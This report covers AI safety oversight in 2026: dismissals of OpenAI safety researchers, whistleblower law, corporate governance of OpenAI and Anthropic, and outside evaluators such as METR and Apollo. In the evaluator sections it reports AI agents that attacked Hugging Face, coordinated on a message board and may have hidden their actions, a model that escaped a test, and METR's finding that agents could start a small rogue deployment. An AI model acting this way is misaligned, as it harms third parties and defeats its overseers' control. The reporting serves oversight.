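On 8 October the fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they asked OpenAI to keep its public promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, maintain open dialogue between its researchers and outside ones, and spell out how staff may work with external organisations. In an internal memo, a research leader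 "strongly" agreed with the recommendations.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it, which rules they broke or what the further breach was. It says it generally keeps individual employment matters private, and an employer can have good legal reasons for that. METR declined to discuss the dismissals with NPR, whose account appears in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

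Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. It had tolerated a good deal of open dissent, and Korbak had posted that he was "very happy" to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what the company did. Wang accepts that she opened an email she shouldn't have seen. But OpenAI dismissed three people central to its most awkward safety questions at about the same time, and Korbak says the only reason he was given was his contact with the evaluator he had been assigned to help. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may find a real breach and welcome it as a reason to dismiss someone. Outsiders can't settle this without the details OpenAI is withholding.

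The effect on colleagues doesn't depend on who is right. They know three people who worked on safety, two of them in close contact with outside evaluators, lost their jobs, and they don't know what was allowed. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak", and Wang said people inside were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit them. Both reports come from people with a grievance. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, noted that current staff had not commented, which could reflect fear or ordinary discretion. He also observed that OpenAI would have professed support for the three recommendations whether or not it meant it. Written rules on outside contact would be better evidence of its support, because staff could hold the company to them.

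### A letter with 1,224 names

Two months earlier, in late July 2026, 1,224 AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", about a week after news of the Hugging Face hack. They wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace development deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

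thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask from the day after publication, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and head of safety. Both companies endorsed the letter.

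Employees are harder to punish when many of them raise an alarm together. OpenAI could fire three researchers and carry on, but it could hardly fire 350 people, including its chief scientist. A worried employee can also see that other people are worried, about one in thirty at OpenAI, and it is hard for a lawmaker to attribute the warning to one person's grudge.

The letter attracted that many signers by asking for little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused them of playing down the risks, and complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's hacks to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately vague but thought the compromise worthwhile. A vague letter can show that insiders are alarmed, but nobody can act on it as they could on a specific test result. And because both companies endorsed the request,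 the letter doesn't show what happens when staff collectively demand something that their employer opposes. Signing the letter didn't prevent Wang's dismissal, though nobody has shown that it played any part in it.

OpenAI's staff had acted together more effectively once before, but against the board that oversaw the company. When the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him, and the attempt to remove him failed. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner appear to have been among the few who did not sign. Mass action by employees advances what most of them want, which may not be stricter oversight.

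### What the law protects

An employee with a specific warning usually has to raise it alone, and legal protection then matters more than the safety of acting as a group. The main measures are California's SB 53, a US federal bill, and the European Union's whistleblower directive, which member states apply through their own laws.

| | SB 53 (California, 2025) | EU directive, applied to the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
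|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only if they report a breach of law | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Which dangers | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could allow theft of advanced AI |
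| Report to whom | State attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a responsible colleague with power to investigate | The company's own channel or a public authority; the public in some cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague with power to act |
| Remedy | Court orders, damages, legal fees | Reinstatement and back pay | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |

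Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds this threshold far too high. Read literally, the law does not protect an employee who warns that they expect 49 deaths, whereas New York's law covers significant harm to a single person. LawAI also finds the definition of a covered employee unclear, since it might include everyone who works on information security or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks.

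SB 53 does more for employees who raise concerns inside the company. A large developer must offer them an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with its directors every quarter. In court, the employee has to show that a protected warning contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. But the state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which a developer counts as large.

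A warning may lead to no action even if the employee who raises it is protected. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken, according to LawAI, and the state's emergency office, which receives developers' own incident reports, lacks clear powers to make a company change course. Of the four steps of correction, SB 53 helps with passing a finding on but does much less to ensure that anyone acts on it.

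European law covers more people and makes retaliation easier to establish in court. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), someone who shows that they made a report and then suffered harm does not have to prove that the report led to the harm. The court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to justify what it did. According to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, whistleblowers are also not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of the law.

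According to Koivula and Koch's guide for would-be whistleblowers, a person may go public if a report has brought no proper response within three months, if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent, or if they have grounds to fear retaliation or collusion by the authorities. The European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, runs an *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that lets people report anonymously and answer follow-up questions.

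The European rules are weak because they protect only people who report a breach of the law, which excludes dangers that the AI Act does not forbid. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the rules cover risks from models that a company uses only internally. The directive's protection was due to extend to breaches of the AI Act on 2 August 2026, the day the EU began enforcing the act. The European Commission said in 2024 that several countries had written the directive into national law badly.

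The U.S. Congress' bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would have neither SB 53's casualty threshold nor Europe's requirement of a breach. An employee could report a failure to respond to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. American law has long used nearly the same test for federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. No contract could waive these rights or force a dispute into private arbitration.

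But it is still a bill. Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November.

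### Would these laws have covered the three researchers?

European law almost certainly would not. It applies to people whose working relationship falls under EU law, and nothing in the public accounts suggests the three had European contracts with OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco.

SB 53 might have covered part of what Korbak and Balesni did. They seem to have been employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and both say they raised the monitoring problem inside the company. They would have to show that they had reasonable cause to believe the problem created a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe. The recent incident in which a model escaped a test and hacked another company would support their case, because the law lists evading the developer's control among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. If a court agreed with them and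 found that their warnings had contributed to their dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove that it had independent reasons for dismissing them. That would require giving a judge details it has not made public.

SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, superiors and certain colleagues, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR. So if OpenAI dismissed Korbak purely for what he told METR, its section on catastrophic risk would not help him, even if everything he said was accurate and part of his job. Wang's position is weaker because the petition she signed disclosed nothing about a particular developer's conduct, and it is less clear that her role made her a covered employee.

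The federal bill would have covered all three as employees, whatever their role, and Korbak and Balesni could have relied on their internal warnings without having to estimate how many people might die. It would also have protected them if they had gone to a member of Congress. But its list also leaves out outside evaluators. It would have protected people who assist an investigation by a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Justice Department or Congress, but METR's investigation was private and OpenAI had agreed to it.

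Lawmakers could close this gap by adding evaluators to the list of people employees may report to. They would have to define which organisations qualify, or a rival or campaign group could call itself an evaluator and collect trade secrets. It would be simpler to require developers to write down what staff may tell evaluators the company has invited in, and to ban punishment for anything said within those terms. The three researchers asked OpenAI for something close to this.

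### Paying people to speak

Protection against retaliation at best restores what an employee has lost, usually after a long dispute. Under the federal bill, for example, a dismissed employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to court only if the department had not decided within 180 days. American financial regulators go further and pay people to come forward.

Congress built that system in response to disasters. The collapse of the energy company Enron, where a "corporate code of silence" had kept insiders quiet, led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act, and the SEC later wrote rules against the agreements companies used to buy silence. The SEC's whistleblower programme, which can pay people who report securities fraud, has enabled the recovery of more than $6.3 billion in sanctions since 2010, according to Koivula and Koch.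 This is good evidence that insiders supply useful information, but it doesn't show how many would have spoken without a reward or how many suffered for speaking.

Paying whistleblowers from fines would be hard to copy for AI safety because it requires large fines. The largest civil penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A whistleblower who received all of it would get about half of what Kokotajlo put at risk by refusing to sign, and a danger that breaks no law would bring no fine. The federal bill contains no rewards. An older law, the False Claims Act, sometimes gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money, but it would help an AI researcher only if the developer had cheated a public customer. For most safety warnings, a public fund would have to pay the reward, and officials would have to decide how much to pay for a warning about a disaster that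 had not happened.

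## Can a company's board or trust overrule its business?

The three dismissed OpenAI researchers addressed their letter to the company's directors and safety committees, who have a power that employees lack. Directors can dismiss a chief executive or cancel a product. But in an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, and most shareholders want the product sold. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to change who elects their directors and what those directors must care about, using four legal devices:

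| Device | Who picks the people in charge | What they can block | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control by a nonprofit | The nonprofit's directors choose their own successors | Anything, by replacing the company's directors | The nonprofit's directors, under a state attorney general's supervision |
| Public benefit corporation | Whoever holds the votes in the company | Nothing extra, but directors may put a public benefit ahead of profit | Directors and shareholders, by amending the charter |
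| Special voting shares held by a trust | The trustees choose their own successors | Whatever the charter allows, usually by electing directors | Whoever the charter names, such as a large majority of shareholders |
| Safety committee of the board | The board | Product releases, if the board has given it that power | The board |

The public benefit corporation does the least on its own. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that neither the statute nor the courts have specified how to strike that balance. Directors may put safety first, but they don't have to.

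All four devices grant formal authority, meaning the legal right to decide. Practical authority is the ability to make a decision stick, and it depends on staff, money and business partners. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal authority to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but lacked the practical authority to keep him out.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion, but the nonprofit's directors kept full control and had no duty to make money for anyone. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". By 2023 Microsoft held 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion. Fried and Reiter reconstruct what followed from press reports:

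- **17 November.** Four of the six directors told Sam Altman in a midday video call that he was out as chief executive and as a director. They were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and made the technology chief, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the chair, resigned in protest. Microsoft heard only minutes beforehand.
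- **18 and 19 November.** Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's own managers pressed for Altman's return. The board refused and replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.
- **20 November.** By now some 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, which threatened a mass move to Microsoft. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
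- **22 November.** The board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, every remaining director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

The directors lost because the company depended on employees who could leave, even though no court had ruled that the directors had exceeded their powers. Microsoft's offer made it easy for employees to leave, and many held shares that a collapse would have made worthless. When a senior manager told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty, one replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That may have been correct in law, but employees were unlikely to accept it from directors who had explained so little to them.

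The board's reasons are still in dispute. Fried and Reiter think concern about safety was at least part of the motive, but allow that the directors may simply have disliked Altman. The complaint about his candour deserves attention because directors learn most of what they know from the managers they supervise. The board reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only after it had happened. Former directors testified at a trial in 2026 that Altman had misled them, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

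Large companies in other industries reduce this dependence with internal auditors, employees who check the company's work and report to a committee of directors as well as to management. An audit team that reported to OpenAI's directors on safety might have told them about ChatGPT, but it would not have helped them keep the staff.

### A warning from an ice-cream company

Critics usually say that boards like OpenAI's will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its employees own shares. Fried and Reiter add that such a board may do too much and defeat its own purpose. They know of only one earlier company that let self-appointed guardians of a mission override investors, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

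When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's "social mission". For about two decades they settled disputes privately. In 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever holdings. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the right to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, against the directors' wishes. Unilever later moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, which in 2025 changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, counting years already served. This removed the chair and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. The directors are challenging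 the changes in court.

At OpenAI, too, Altman ended up in charge and most of the directors left. Sutskever and Murati later left to found rival companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result, though researchers who leave can do safety work elsewhere. Their theory rests on only two cases, and Fried has worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The quiet years at Ben & Jerry's are also some evidence that its board had influence, since directors who might make trouble can win concessions privately. But the bylaw change shows that a board's power depends heavily on who can rewrite the rules, even when everyone had treated the board as impossible to remove.

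### What the attorneys general won

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would be a large shareholder without control. SoftBank, an investor, had reportedly made new funding conditional on a change in corporate form. But because OpenAI began as a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state.

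After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and the final settlement came in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The charter also protects them from liability for doing so, which removes one excuse for not acting.

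The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers.

OpenAI's signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) contains most of the means of enforcement. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors, and the 21 days begin only once the notice is complete. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and senior company staff must be available to meet with his office every quarter. A San Francisco court hears disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

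OpenAI dropped the central part of its plan even though it had money and investors. This is the best evidence so far that outsiders can make a leading developer give up something it wanted. The attorneys general succeeded where OpenAI's board had failed in 2023, partly because employees could not defeat them by resigning.

The agreement still leaves ways around it. The Foundation's board can decide to give up its special shares, and California would get notice of the resulting change but could not veto it, though the attorney general could go to court. Fried and Reiter list eight Foundation directors, including Altman, and nearly all of them also sit on the company's board. OpenAI promised that within a year at least one director besides Kolter would serve only the Foundation, but two such directors could not outvote the other six. Those six would have to overrule decisions they had made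 as company directors. The company's own compliance chief helps provide the annual training they must take on their separate duties.

The agreement also doesn't give Kolter's committee its own auditors. It does entitle the Foundation to free help from the company's employees when the Foundation's mission reasonably requires it, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's view prevails. The Foundation could use that clause to build an audit team.

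State officials can also come under pressure. California's attorney general is elected, and the first promise in the agreement is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state. There is no evidence that this promise made the attorney general more lenient. But Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company came back to ask for changes.

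A private lawsuit achieved less. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now owns a rival developer, sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. He wanted Altman removed, the 2025 restructuring undone and $150 billion in damages, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late (his main claim had a three-year time limit), and the judge agreed. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that Musk planned to appeal and that an antitrust claim remained open. So no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promise, and enforcing its new promises falls mainly to the two attorneys general.

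Microsoft's position has changed too, though OpenAI still depends on it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that artificial general intelligence exists, whichever comes first. If the Foundation stopped a dangerous line of research, Microsoft might already know how to continue it.

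### Anthropic's trust

During the crisis at OpenAI, clients and investors asked Anthropic's top lawyer, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it designed its structure, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could imagine it happening.

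Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and gave it a special class of shares, Class T. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, these shares let the trustees elect and remove a number of directors that grows over time. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, but the directors it elects could vote to do so. Restraining the company would therefore require trustees to act, directors to follow them, and staff to stay.

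AI Lab Watch complained in 2024 that Anthropic's stockholders could also apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, under terms that the company had not published. Fried and Reiter defend the arrangement. They argue that guardians who know that a large majority of investors can remove them will push the company toward their own goals without going too far, and so will avoid a fiasco like OpenAI's. They admit that the trustees are weakest when safety is most expensive to investors.

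In October 2026 Anthropic published its application to sell shares to the public, which sets out a new division of voting power. Public investors will buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The seven co-founders will together hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, no matter how many other shares exist. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so four of them can decide any shareholder vote on general matters. The trust still elects and removes a majority of the board.

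A listing normally exposes a company to shareholders who want quick profits, and this design largely shuts them out. It does less to protect the trust from the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees support them. Employees who aren't founders vote on special matters through a separate class of shares, roughly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If that reading is right, the people the trust is supposed to check share the power to override it. The founders' part of this power will eventually expire, and thezvi thinks the trust would really run the company only then.

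Because a single holder, the trust, can elect most of Anthropic's board, the Nasdaq stock exchange treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from some independence rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations.

It is also unclear how independent the trust's choices have been. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that trust-appointed directors had become a majority. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, tried to work out from public announcements which directors the company was counting, and concluded that they probably included Daniela Amodei. He also found that the trust's two specialists in AI safety had gone, leaving only three trustees, with backgrounds in global health, national security and economics. One of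 them, the former central banker Ben Bernanke, had endorsed a book warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, but trustees who can't judge a technical warning themselves must rely on the company to tell them whether it is serious.

Anthropic has more room than OpenAI had in 2023 to absorb a costly decision. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to thezvi. It has also promised to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, or roughly $45 billion to $64 billion a year, and it cannot cancel most of those contracts. If sales stopped entirely, its savings would cover those payments for two to three years. A trust that wanted to hold back a model would have time to argue its case, but the company would still owe the payments in the meantime.

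### Restraint or reassurance?

Most developers have nothing comparable. Gioino notes that Sutskever and Murati, who lived through the crisis at OpenAI, did not adopt such a structure in their own companies. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, went public in 2026 with power concentrated in Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Shareholders elsewhere have not been much of a substitute. For years Meta resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle complaints about the issue.

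A foundation or trust at least gives someone the right to overrule the business, but it is harder to establish whether anyone uses that right. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that Kolter, asked whether his committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, declined to say because its proceedings are confidential.

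OpenAI withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. Its head of safety systems explained the decision, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* does not mention the committee. Managers may have decided alone, or because they expected the committee to object. Either way the model stayed off the market, but when managers want to release something dangerous, a committee will help only if it can overrule them.

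The evidence so far favours the optimists on corporate structure, because the attorneys general stopped OpenAI from shedding its nonprofit's control. It favours the sceptics on safety decisions, because nobody has shown that the Foundation's committee or Anthropic's trust has ever stopped a release that management wanted. The judgement on safety decisions could change if OpenAI published, perhaps a year late to protect trade secrets, how many releases the committee reviewed, how many it delayed or altered against management's wishes, and whether the members who objected stayed on the committee. For Anthropic, the equivalent evidence would be the trustees electing or removing a director over the founders' objection.

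California's attorney general could ask members of the Foundation's board for the committee's record without waiting for publication, since they must be available to meet his office twice a year.

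## Can outside evaluators stay independent of the companies they examine?

Directors and trustees who can't judge a technical warning need someone other than the company's managers to judge it, and so do regulators and the public. A few small organisations now offer to do this. The most prominent is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that gives AI models long, complex tasks to see what they can do without human help.

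An evaluator must meet four conditions to be independent. It needs the expertise to tell a dangerous result from a harmless one, and access to the models, records and staff that would reveal a problem. Its funding should not depend on its conclusions. It must also be free to publish unwelcome findings without the company blocking or rewriting them. A company can mislead an evaluator that lacks expertise or access, and can capture one that relies on the company for money or permission to publish.

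Access is the main obstacle to independence, because only the company can grant it. A developer can reward a gentle report by inviting the evaluator back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, makes this point in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, saying that evaluators have "very privileged access" and know "that it comes at a cost".

### A study that companies could quit

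In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning, and see private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside a developer could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that such agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

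Under some earlier arrangements, METR had to submit its reports for approval. This time the companies saw a draft a week before publication and had no right to veto it. But each company decided which of its private information METR could use, and until it made that decision, it could leave without any announcement. Readers would therefore not have known if a fifth developer had joined and then left.

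METR openly described how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It objected to redactions (material removed at a company's request) only when they seemed important enough. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary caution, but avoiding comparisons does the public more harm, because customers and officials need them to put pressure on the least careful developer.

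### Six days inside OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in outsiders while its own inquiry was still under way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the investigation went. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both nonprofits.

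On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test contributed.

The agreement excluded nearly everything about OpenAI's conduct. The investigators could not assess its safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. They could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out misconduct during training since May and a later break-in to its own systems.

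OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It supplied about 285 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board where the agents coordinated.

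The investigators then checked whether the new set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Other evaluators who must rely on material from the company they are examining could use the same method. To withhold awkward transcripts, a company would also have to alter the message board to match, which is harder to do without leaving traces.

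The investigators could not read everything in six days. Some transcripts ran to millions of words, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the misconduct, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the outline of the terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They stated on the first page that, apart from the redactions they had described, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a footnote, they admitted worrying that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They wrote that this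 worry had affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but that they stood by their findings.

According to The Decoder, METR had already said that a thorough inquiry would involve tracing the misbehaviour to particular training runs and assessing whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. The investigators conducted a narrower inquiry, which could establish the basic facts sooner. The public learned a great deal about what the agents had done, but much less about whether OpenAI had been careless, which a regulator would have wanted to know.

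### What evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. He said they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". But two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports.

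The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The worry has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public AI models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Some information also matters to both safety and competition. For example, the public could use data on how much a training method speeds up progress to judge how soon a danger may arrive, but a competitor could use it to decide what to copy.

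Anthropic announced its answer on 15 October, a system with three tiers. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes them:

- Evaluators in the first tier study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
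- Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public.
- The third tier adds access much like an employee's. METR is the only member so far, with six researchers who have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems.

The first tier creates a bad incentive. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review, when it will already have read SecureBio's criticism. The company describes the first tier as a time for new evaluators to learn how its models work and build a relationship. That is reasonable for a few months, but Anthropic could remove the incentive by setting a date on which approval lapses regardless of what the evaluator finds.

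OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research is to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and to assess whether OpenAI would notice. METR is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by reward. Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave, and cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. A longer follow-up may come in early 2027. Goodfire is to study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi reproduces much of the announcement and many of the terms.

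The table compares the main examinations of 2026 for which such details are public. It includes METR's August-to-October study of how quickly Anthropic's research is speeding up.

| Examination | Size and length | What the company may remove | Can the evaluator say so? | Use of staff conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on four developers | One month | Any of its own non-public information | Yes, though METR did so only for gaps it thought highly relevant | The company approves any non-public information |
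| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Three people, six days | Any non-public information except the outline of the terms | Yes | Allowed, subject to redaction |
| METR on Anthropic's research speed | About 11 weeks | Any non-public information | Yes | Allowed, subject to redaction |
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Six people, from October | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Yes, and it can dispute the redaction | Anthropic encourages staff to talk as they would to colleagues |
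| Apollo, embedded at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Yes, and it can explain the effect on its conclusions | Only if OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo establishes it separately |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports Anthropic's encouragement to its staff. OpenAI's rule for Apollo is much stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored alerts from a monitoring system. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI attests to it or if Apollo finds the ignored alerts itself. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm the accusations that are hardest to prove without its help.

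Apollo must also tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including the main technical contact for METR's investigation, an employee with something awkward to report would need courage to start such a conversation. The day before Anthropic announced its tiers, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

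### OpenAI's promise and its terms

These terms give the evaluators much less than Altman's "employee-like access". OpenAI employees can read the company's internal Slack messages and talk to any colleague. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out to Boise State Public Radio that none of the evaluators has Slack, and she thought only two of the four could really talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the evaluators' teams. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed.

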